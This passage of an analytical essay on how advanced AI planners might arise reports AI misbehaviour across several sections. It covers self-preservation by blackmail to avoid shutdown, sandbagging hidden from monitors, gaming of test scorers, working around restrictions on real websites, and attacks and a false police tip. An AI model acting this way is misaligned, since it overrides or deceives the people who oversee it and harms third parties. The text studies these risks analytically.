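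Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, and Cotra thought the match surprisingly good. I would not rely on it, because METR had warned in May that such surveys have difficulty getting well-calibrated answers. Writing ten times as much code also doesn't produce ten times as much research. METR researcher Thomas Kwa pointed out that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit.

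Another possible measure is the share of research that AI leads. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. But even a sizeable share would speed up research only modestly by itself. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.33 times as fast (1/0.75). To double the pace with that share, AI would also have to speed up the research that people still lead.

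### Is it happening elsewhere?

In an interview published in November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker condition than AI improving itself without human help.

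The article also links this help to a faster launch schedule, but more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. If discoveries are getting harder to find, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. That help would then be a major factor in the lab's progress, even though progress was no faster than before. An interview remark without measurements is weaker evidence than METR's figures for Anthropic.

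Those figures are hard to extend to other companies, since the speed-up drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when the comparison includes other developers' models. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

If experiments are the bottleneck, much depends on how well AI chooses them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight research tasks, including selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill wouldn't affect the score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts also attempted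 the tasks with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts to reach the same results (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about one-thirtieth as much. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since.

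Their final scores showed no such acceleration and doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period, measured against the experts' results. So the newest models reach a good result much sooner, but the quality of their final results is improving at the old rate. Speed helps a research loop if each result leads quickly to the next question, but it helps less if progress depends on results that current methods would not produce, however quickly they were applied.

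When Jaffe and Sherburn added their efficiency trend to an existing forecasting model, the estimated probability that better experimental judgement alone would set off runaway growth rose from 51 to 88 percent. This estimate assumes that the trend continues and that it applies to research at the leading companies, but the eight tasks were deliberately easy to check and gave quick feedback.

AI does worse at choosing what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77 percent of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals based on the research literature as of 2025, then compared them with what researchers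 published in 2026. The agents chose similar broad directions but fell far behind the researchers on concrete approaches.

Both benchmarks score answers by how well they agree with people's, so a good idea that nobody else had would count as a mistake. Even so, the results are consistent with METR's finding that people are still needed for the most important parts of the work.

The evidence makes it likely that AI was speeding up research at one leading company by late 2026. We can't yet tell which row of the table we are in, because a doubling of the pace is compatible with all three. Even a loop that eventually slows can begin with a burst of progress when AI takes over work that people used to do. We could distinguish the three by whether the speed-up itself keeps growing after that. This may be difficult to see, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,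 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### A planner that nobody quite designed

Recursive improvement lets developers reach the existing designs for a planner sooner, but doesn't add another design. Research agents could write the automatic tests that reward a model for finishing month-long projects, find a better way to divide work in a scaffold, or search for a new kind of AI. Each of these would help the others. For example, a better scaffold makes research agents better.

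Automating AI research could also leave people knowing less about the planner they end up with. TasteVal shows on a small scale how this might happen. One model chose the experiments without ever seeing the code, which a separate agent wrote. Two more models monitored the messages between them, and another audited the finished runs for cheating. People confirmed the cases it flagged.

Suppose a company ran its whole research department like that, and the resulting model turned out to plan over months and to understand who could shut it down. The company would have a complete record of what its agents had done, but an investigator might have to read thousands of changes to find the few that mattered. The reasons for those changes would be in text written by other models, which doesn't always reflect how those models reached their decisions. Engineers already have a poor understanding of what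 goes on inside the networks they train, and in this case they might not understand the training recipe either.

The agents doing the research may themselves be planners, as in Cotra's story of Alex, and could then influence their successors' goals. The pathway doesn't require this, since Drexler's bounded services could do much of the same research without any goals beyond their current task, and the loop would still speed up.

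The loop is hard for a government to track because it runs on models that companies haven't released. Mowshowitz noted that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear only when the internal models were included. The figures that would show an outsider how strong the loop is are also the ones a company has most reason to hide from its competitors.

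Speed also makes outside checks harder. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to reach its estimate, while the seventh doubling in the top row of the table takes about nine weeks.

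## Would it take a different kind of AI from today's?

The pathways described so far all start from a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed after deployment. Some researchers think no amount of training, scaffolding or automated research will enable such a network to run a large project for years without help. If they are right, the first advanced planner will need a different design, and it may come from outside today's leading companies.

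### Evolution or paradigm shift

Genewein and colleagues distinguish an *evolution* of present methods from a *paradigm shift*. Evolutions are improvements that many researchers already pursue with the largest models, such as lasting memory, much longer inputs and *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning after its release. A paradigm shift would be a bigger change, such as a new architecture or chips that imitate nerve cells. Researchers would probably turn to one only when evolutions stopped producing progress.

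They reported fairly broad agreement that the present recipe won't reach human-level AGI as it stands. The dispute is over whether developers can add what is missing to a language model. The line between a new paradigm and an improvement to current methods is also unclear. Genewein and colleagues list explicit world models as a possible paradigm shift, but they discuss building better world models into AI agents as part of the evolution of current methods.

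### The missing-ingredient argument

An employee who spends a year on a project learns from it and judges the next problem better, but a language model begins every job with the same weights and can only read notes saved from earlier work by its scaffold. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues that notes aren't enough. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026), he imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

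His reason is that a model has a fixed number of layers to interpret its input before it produces each word. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and this chain may be longer than the layers allow. In his view, writing notes doesn't help, because the model must read them with the same unchanged weights. A human student's brain changes over weeks of study, so the same page becomes easier to read.

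One critic replied in the comments that notes can carry conclusions from the last layers back to the first, and that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself. The critic also doubted that automating AI research requires inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. Another commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a method from the company Sakana that turns a document directly into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote, though a large developer could.

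The other ingredient critics often mention is learning from little data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is at least 50,000 times as much.

Larger models need less data, but this can't close the gap on its own. A standard formula for a language model's prediction error is

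*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Suppose a developer has balanced *N* and *D* to get the lowest error from a fixed computing budget. Making *N* infinite removes the middle term, and the same error then requires less data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the commonly cited values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, that factor is about 8.5. Patel puts it at roughly ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve altogether.

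*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a forum essay, attributes much of the gap to unfair comparisons. People come to a new task with years of experience. In one experiment it describes, players finished a simple video game in less than two minutes, but took more than 20 when researchers disguised objects such as ladders and enemies. Self-driving software also has to fit on a car's computer, which holds a network thousands of times smaller than a human brain, counting each parameter as one synapse.

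Patel had answers to some of this. He argued that the human genome is too small to store a trained network, and that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else despite receiving far less sensory data. But he accepted that the gap may not matter much commercially, because a company can train a model very wastefully and spread the cost over billions of uses.

### What systems did in 2026

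Today's models can already carry out some very long jobs. Genewein and colleagues mention that models translated Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. No person could do that so fast, and the models didn't need a new paradigm. But tests can check a translated program piece by piece. Byrnes's much harder standard for AGI is that an AI system should write a business plan, found the company and bring it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help.

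Failure at long tasks doesn't prove that the model is missing something it needs. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, blame the websites and business software that agents have to use, which shuffle search results, show outdated stock information and time out. If each of six steps in a purchase works 90 percent of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only 53 percent of the time. But their calculation allows no retries. An agent that noticed each failure and could retry the step once, with the same odds, would succeed about 94 percent of the time. Human buyers usually complete their purchases on the same unreliable websites, so unreliable software can explain only part of why agents do worse.

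### Other ways to build a planner

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to build planning into AI from the start, and set out his design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his company AMI.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to clear a blocked aisle. One module proposes a series of movements, and a world model predicts the result of each. A third module scores the predicted results, for example by whether the aisle is clear and nothing is broken. The system adjusts the movements until the score is good, carries out the first one, observes the scene again and replans. The world model predicts a compact summary of the scene, because predicting every pixel would waste computation on details that don't affect the plan.

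Such a system would plan by design, so inspectors wouldn't have to search a network to find out whether it planned. They would know which module contained the objective, though the summaries the system used for planning might be as hard to read as any other network's activity. The system would become strategically aware only if its world model covered people and institutions as well as objects such as boxes.

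Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI has $1.03 billion in funding, and that research from LeCun's circle in May 2026 found current world models to be brittle. World models are also being built with more familiar methods. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that generates and simulates three-dimensional scenes. It is a pretrained transformer, the architecture behind language models, and it improves as its developers use more computing power to train it.

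Byrnes expects a different design, brain-like model-based reinforcement learning. The system would learn a world model from its own experience, imagine what would follow from possible actions, and favour those it expected to be rewarding. Unlike LeCun's proposal as described above, this one requires the system to keep learning throughout its working life. It could come to understand power the same way it learned anything else, by seeing what happens to those who have it.

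Existing programs show parts of this on a small scale. According to the forum essay on sample efficiency, Dreamer 4 learned a simulator of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised inside the simulator and learned to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions, without playing the real game during training. Another program, EfficientZero V2, beat the human standard on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play per game. But in a game that requires long exploration, it scored about 100 points, compared with a person's 70,000.

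Other researchers would copy the brain more literally. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares two such routes with AI that programmers devise from scratch. *Neuromorphic* AI borrows key features of the brain's architecture. The term often refers to low-level features, such as cells that communicate in brief spikes, but Eth defines it broadly enough to include Byrnes's design. *Whole brain emulation* means scanning one person's brain and running a detailed model of it on a computer.

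| Route | What developers need most | Where planning would come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI from scratch | Computing hardware and AI research | The algorithm or its training |
| Neuromorphic AI | Hardware and a conceptual understanding of the brain | Learning machinery like the brain's |
| Whole brain emulation | More hardware, detailed knowledge of the brain and very small probes | The person whose brain was scanned |

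Eth thought emulation unlikely without probes that could record inside a living brain at a scale smaller than a cell, because much of the brain's processing happens at that scale. The problem with copying only low-level features is that brains learn under constraints that computer chips don't have. The essay on sample efficiency also found that learning rules modelled on biology don't work as well as the standard method on large networks.

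Eth ranked neuromorphic AI as the least safe of the three, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It would be as messy as a brain, which would make it hard to give it chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that an emulated person might keep. Eth ranked emulations as the safest, partly because psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. Bostrom nevertheless leaned towards building AI from scratch first, because something more powerful would probably follow emulations and people would then face a second dangerous transition. Eth replied that carefully chosen emulations, thinking much faster than we do, would be better at managing that transition. Research on emulation could also produce neuromorphic AI by accident, because both depend on neuroscience.

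An emulated person would be able to plan and would understand power without any training. Running a general's brain at 1,000 times normal speed might also provide the advanced capability.

### Byrnes's sudden arrival

Most people who expect a new paradigm take comfort from it, because it seems to put advanced AI further off. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that it could arrive with almost no warning:

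1. A much better method exists. People build companies and sciences without outside help, so some algorithm can do it. Byrnes credits mainly the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm. The genome has room for only a fairly simple design.
2. The method needs little computing power. From his view of what the brain computes, Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system. He puts the training at less than a thousandth of GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten leading data-centre chips of 2022 could do that in a little over three weeks at full speed.
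3. It looks unimpressive until late. Language models get a great deal of human knowledge cheaply by imitating text. A brain-like system has to work its way up from nothing, so most of the research comes before it can do anything that language models can't.
4. Little work then remains. Developers can enlarge the system, speed it up and copy it. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time.
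5. A small group could therefore have a superintelligence before anyone had sold or widely tested an earlier version. Takeoff would be sharp even without recursive improvement, and one system could gain the power to overrule everyone else.

One objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes answered that people had also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize, so a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. He also expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like a search engine, and so to play little part in finding the new paradigm. That expectation looks weaker now. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, among AI's recent achievements, and a system that can do original mathematics might also help find the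 new paradigm.

In the most detailed reply beneath the essay, a commenter accepts that a new paradigm may come but expects weaker versions first. Developers would combine these with language models and run them on enormous clusters, so a system that automates much of AI research would appear more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter adds that language models also have a simple core that would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took years of work to reach their present level.

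Byrnes challenged his critics to name the bottleneck that would keep a promising system from advancing rapidly. The reply is that early versions might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, and that removing this waste takes time. It also includes an estimate, based on the Go program AlphaGo Zero, that getting from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more computation. Even 300 times Byrnes's own figure would be 6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what GPT-4 needed, which would be too much for the gaming card but not for a large company.

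The essay on sample efficiency disputes the second step. Most known ways to learn more from less data use extra computation to imagine outcomes or replay old experience, and the essay estimates that training AGI would take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best gaming card. The second step seems the weakest part of Byrnes's case, since he offers his low figure as a guess and leaves its defence to other writing. A new paradigm seems more likely to appear inside a well-funded company, with a year or more of visibly improving versions, than in a basement.

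### Planning for an unlikely case

Byrnes's scenario matters even if it is unlikely, because policies that work for the other pathways would fail in it. A government that monitors large data centres would miss a training run on ten chips, and Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could carry one out. A safety test would show only what the system had learned so far, and it could learn the rest later. He also warns that campaigns against language models may help the people trying to replace them. MTAIR, a project that maps arguments about AI risk, also includes neuromorphic AI and brain emulation in its list of routes.

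Forecasters have very little to work with here, because a discovery that nobody has made has no trend to extrapolate. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* falls back on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which things last about as long again as they have lasted so far. If the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of a comparable one within *t* years is

*t* / (*t* + *a*).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of the next breakthrough within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years for his paradigm. The rule shows that needing a breakthrough doesn't necessarily mean waiting decades. But it uses only the transformer's age, and the next breakthrough might not improve planning.

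It can be hard to say whether a forecast came true. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Genewein and colleagues still considered it missing that year, but others would point to methods like Doc-to-LoRA as progress.

If a language model trained without linear algebra learned it from textbooks and extended it, Byrnes's main argument against language models would fail. An ordinary language-model agent that built a large company alone would be even stronger evidence that no shift to a different kind of AI is needed. A shift would seem more likely to be needed if leading models stopped improving at long, hard-to-check projects while their developers kept adding computation, or if a small system that had never imitated human text began doing useful intellectual work.

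The absence of such a system is weaker evidence than it seems. Critics who expect years of weaker versions first can take some reassurance from not seeing any, but Byrnes predicts that almost nothing would be visible until shortly before the end.

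## Which paths have the systems built so far taken?

By late 2026, the leading AI systems met Carlsmith's capability condition in at least one field and could plan technical jobs that would take a person days. There is much less evidence that they plan with an understanding of power. Their developers built them by combining several of the pathways.

### Better than the best humans at what?

Code-breaking is a task that confers power, since anyone who can forge a digital signature can pass off malicious software as a genuine update.

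In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which two years of expert review had missed. It effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so at a strength of 128 bits an attacker needs about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computation. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and PostQuantum.com reported that its designers withdrew it the next day.

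Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google and four other companies jointly urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography in a statement. Three US government bodies issued their own statement on recent advances. Mowshowitz was still waiting for a clearer picture of what had happened, so these statements are weak evidence about what AI contributed.

AI research also confers power, and Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time more efficiently than the best human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. Yet leading models still do badly at some ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research institute Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

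Carlsmith's definition allows for this unevenness because it requires only *some* set of powerful tasks. HAWK probably meets it for cryptography, though a researcher was involved. HAWK gives no evidence about persuasion or political strategy, which a system would need to deal with people who wanted to stop it.

### How long a job can a model finish?

The most widely used measure of long-horizon ability is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

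ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α reflects the agent's ability and β shows how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its success varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is much shorter when more reliability is required. If β were 0.6 (an invented but plausible value), GPT-5's 80 percent horizon would be about 28 minutes.

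The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. So success at such a task is fairly good evidence of planning in Carlsmith's sense.

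Horizons grew faster than the supply of tasks long enough to measure them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had more than doubled its supply of tasks that take eight hours or longer, but still had only 31. It warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

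In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. That fits the earlier data, for which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 (confidence interval 104 to 158).

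The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. The forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which the public data can't rule out.

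A doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the data to determine how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. It barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also point out that 29 percent of the human times came from an expert rather than from METR's usual trials.

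Some agents passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, like the billing model that edits its own tests. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that the automatic scorer had passed on tasks longer than eight hours for this reason. These are the longest tasks, where evidence of planning matters most.

### Where long jobs go wrong

METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success. Work inside a company usually has neither advantage, and results on the two kinds of work differ greatly.

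Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolation gave the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

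Part of this gap may come from how people measure the length of a task. METR's human testers are new to each task, and METR thinks its times overestimate what someone familiar with the project would need. A job that takes an OpenAI engineer 12 minutes might take a contractor an hour or two. Staff may also give a model jobs that nobody could complete as described. But these effects would have to be very large to account for a factor of 33, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

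METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement, such as designing new tests of AI ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving, and newer models such as Opus 5.5 designed tests at a level METR called "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

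To study why agents fail, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more. They then lengthened the tasks by inserting steps that an agent could not skip or by joining several tasks together.

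As tasks got longer, faulty plans and lost information became the main causes of failure. One agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data, so there was no way to recover when the move failed. Other agents forgot a condition they had been following. An AI judge sorted the failures into seven categories. On a sample of 40 runs, its labels agreed well with people's (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but people agreed less well with one another (0.61), so the boundaries between the categories are unclear.

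Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models alone won't fix this and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which comes from one generation of models. The time horizons METR measures have since grown many times over, although better training and scaffolds may have contributed as much as size. A task made by joining several separate ones tests whether an agent can keep track of many goals, and METR wouldn't count it as a long task.

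The failures matter for the APS definition because Carlsmith's 2025 conditions require an agent to stay coherent enough to finish its plan. Chen and colleagues call an agent coherent if its actions keep following one evolving picture of the goal. In the papers they surveyed, agents drifted from their goals, lost track of earlier decisions and declared half-finished jobs complete. The best systems of late 2026 therefore count as planners on technical work with a clear test of success, often over days. On less well-defined work they still plan, but they can't be relied on to finish their plans.

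### What do models understand about their situation?

Strategic awareness is the hardest of the three properties to test, and researchers have mostly tested situational awareness instead. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were which. When a test was compared with a real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, and people did better.

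A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only during tests, so this ability makes every other safety test harder to interpret. But recognizing tests does not amount to strategic awareness, which involves understanding power.

Newer models can still get their situation badly wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes security exercises in which Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected to the open internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library.

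Anthropic then edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but kept attacking, so a false belief about its situation can't fully explain its behavior. In all of these incidents, the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercise. They didn't coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done, and some tried to stop the task.

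Other tests come much closer to Carlsmith's question about what would happen if a system tried to keep people from switching it off. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, a model handling email for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and found a damaging secret about the executive. Leading models often threatened to reveal the secret. To do that, a model has to recognize that being shut down would limit what it could do, and that the secret gives it leverage over the executive.

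Anthropic later traced Claude's behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and said it had removed the behaviour from newer models (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). This explanation doesn't settle whether the model was planning, since someone who learned about blackmail from films can still plan to blackmail a colleague. But if the model was only continuing a familiar story, the behaviour should disappear in situations that don't resemble such a story.

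In later test cases from Anthropic, which are less like a film plot, models altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was acting on their behalf. Their goals included protecting another model, influencing an evaluation and steering a human coworker. These goals all concern who controls what, which suggests that models can use some understanding of power when they plan. However, researchers built the cases to bring out such behaviour, and a few striking examples can't show how often it would happen in normal use.

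Monitoring of normal use is more reassuring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found no long-range strategic deception. The model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 percent. At a million responses a day, those limits would still allow up to 100 evasions and two clear lies daily. The more serious problem is that these figures leave out any evasion or deception the monitoring failed to recognise.

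### Two reports of misbehaviour

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and that nobody intended. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case, which Fortune also covered, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

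A planner whose training rewarded finished jobs would likely work around obstacles without thinking about power beyond the job at hand. A model planning for power would also do something like keep its new access for later use or hide it. The report is good evidence that agents treat some human restrictions as problems to solve, which is concerning in itself because an instruction to stop is also a restriction.

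OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, reports that staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when told the work would make AI more capable, and about 10 percent when told it was safety research. It didn't disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

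The result shows that the purpose of the work can change how well a model does it, even when the task is the same. OpenAI found that the drop in performance went together with the model's ethical doubts, for example about teaching other models to evade monitors, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model was protecting AI systems from human control. OpenAI also said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks.

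A test could separate the two explanations by comparing how well the model does on safety research that would restrict it and on equally distasteful research that would not. A model planning for power should do worse on the first kind. Until someone runs such a test, the finding is better evidence of concealment than of strategy. It still weakens the reassurance from Mythos Preview's monitoring, because it shows that a different company's monitors could miss persistent, concealed behaviour in a leading model.

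Strategic awareness therefore seems to be partly present. Leading models know a great deal about power, and in constructed tests they have used that knowledge in short plans. Nobody has shown a model pursuing power over a long period, or for a goal that outlasted its task. A strict reader of Carlsmith's definition could reasonably say that no system of 2026 fully has all three properties. But the definition sets no minimum length for a plan, so a more generous reader could say that a few systems already have them in a narrow form.

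### How developers made them

The pathways have mixed thoroughly in Claude. Anthropic attributes the blackmail to text that the model absorbed in training, and its remedy was further training. The finished model works inside scaffolds such as Claude Code. The monitoring of Mythos Preview also had a category for *subagents* (helpers to which an agent hands part of its job) that gain more permissions than they should. Claude also does part of the research behind its successors.

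OpenAI's models have a similar history. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's safety work and its other work grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Before METR measures a model's time horizon, it chooses a scaffold for that model, which is sometimes the developer's own product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. So even the standard measure of a model's planning ability reflects both the model and its scaffold, and Chen and colleagues found that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can finish.

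Reinforcement learning has probably contributed most to the recent growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. It works best where a program can check the answer, and Newsroom America reports that it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. Scaffolds should help with judgement as well as code, so if they were the main cause, progress would probably be more even than it is.

Cotra's 2022 recipe has held up fairly well, except that it relied on people's judgements for much of the reward. A model skilled at pleasing those people should do well at tasks that depend on judgement, but today's models lag at those tasks. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour also doesn't fit well with "playing the training game", because a model that cared only about its score would not give up points on safety research. It might do so if it believed that nobody was training it at the time, so the idea could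 still be right, but only with that added assumption.

Drexler's expectation of bounded services and systems with many components has also held up, although the components are less specialised than Drexler described. Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork of weaker agents has matched events less well so far, because a few very capable models have done the longest jobs and teams of agents have mostly done more of what those models could already do.

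The by-product argument has also gained some support. OpenAI wanted a model good at research, and reinforcement learning produced one that covertly held back on some of that research. OpenAI neither asked for this disposition nor noticed it at first. The model could already plan, however, so this isn't the accidental planner that Carlsmith worried about.

In 2023, Matteucci and colleagues could rate ChatGPT as having no agency or strategic planning. Three years later, its developer was studying why a successor concealed poor work. The systems built in between involved no change of paradigm in Genewein and colleagues' sense, which counts against the view that long technical plans require one. That view could still be right about running a company or choosing a research direction, where success takes years to confirm and reinforcement learning therefore gets little feedback.

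## Which features tell the scenarios apart?

Real systems mix the pathways, so it often makes more sense to ask about a system's separate features than which pathway it took. Some features describe how a planner comes to exist: whether anyone meant to build it, where its planning happens, whether people can read that planning, whether it has one part or many, and whether it needs a new paradigm. Others describe what happens next: how fast AI improves, how many systems dominate, what goals they have, and how strongly competition pushes people to use them.

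Shah makes the same division in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. A threat model in Shah's sense combines a *development model* of how people come to build powerful AI with a *risk model* of how that AI leads to catastrophe. Safety researchers need the risk model to find solutions and the development model to make sure those solutions apply to real systems. Shah adds that both models should describe the same kind of AI.

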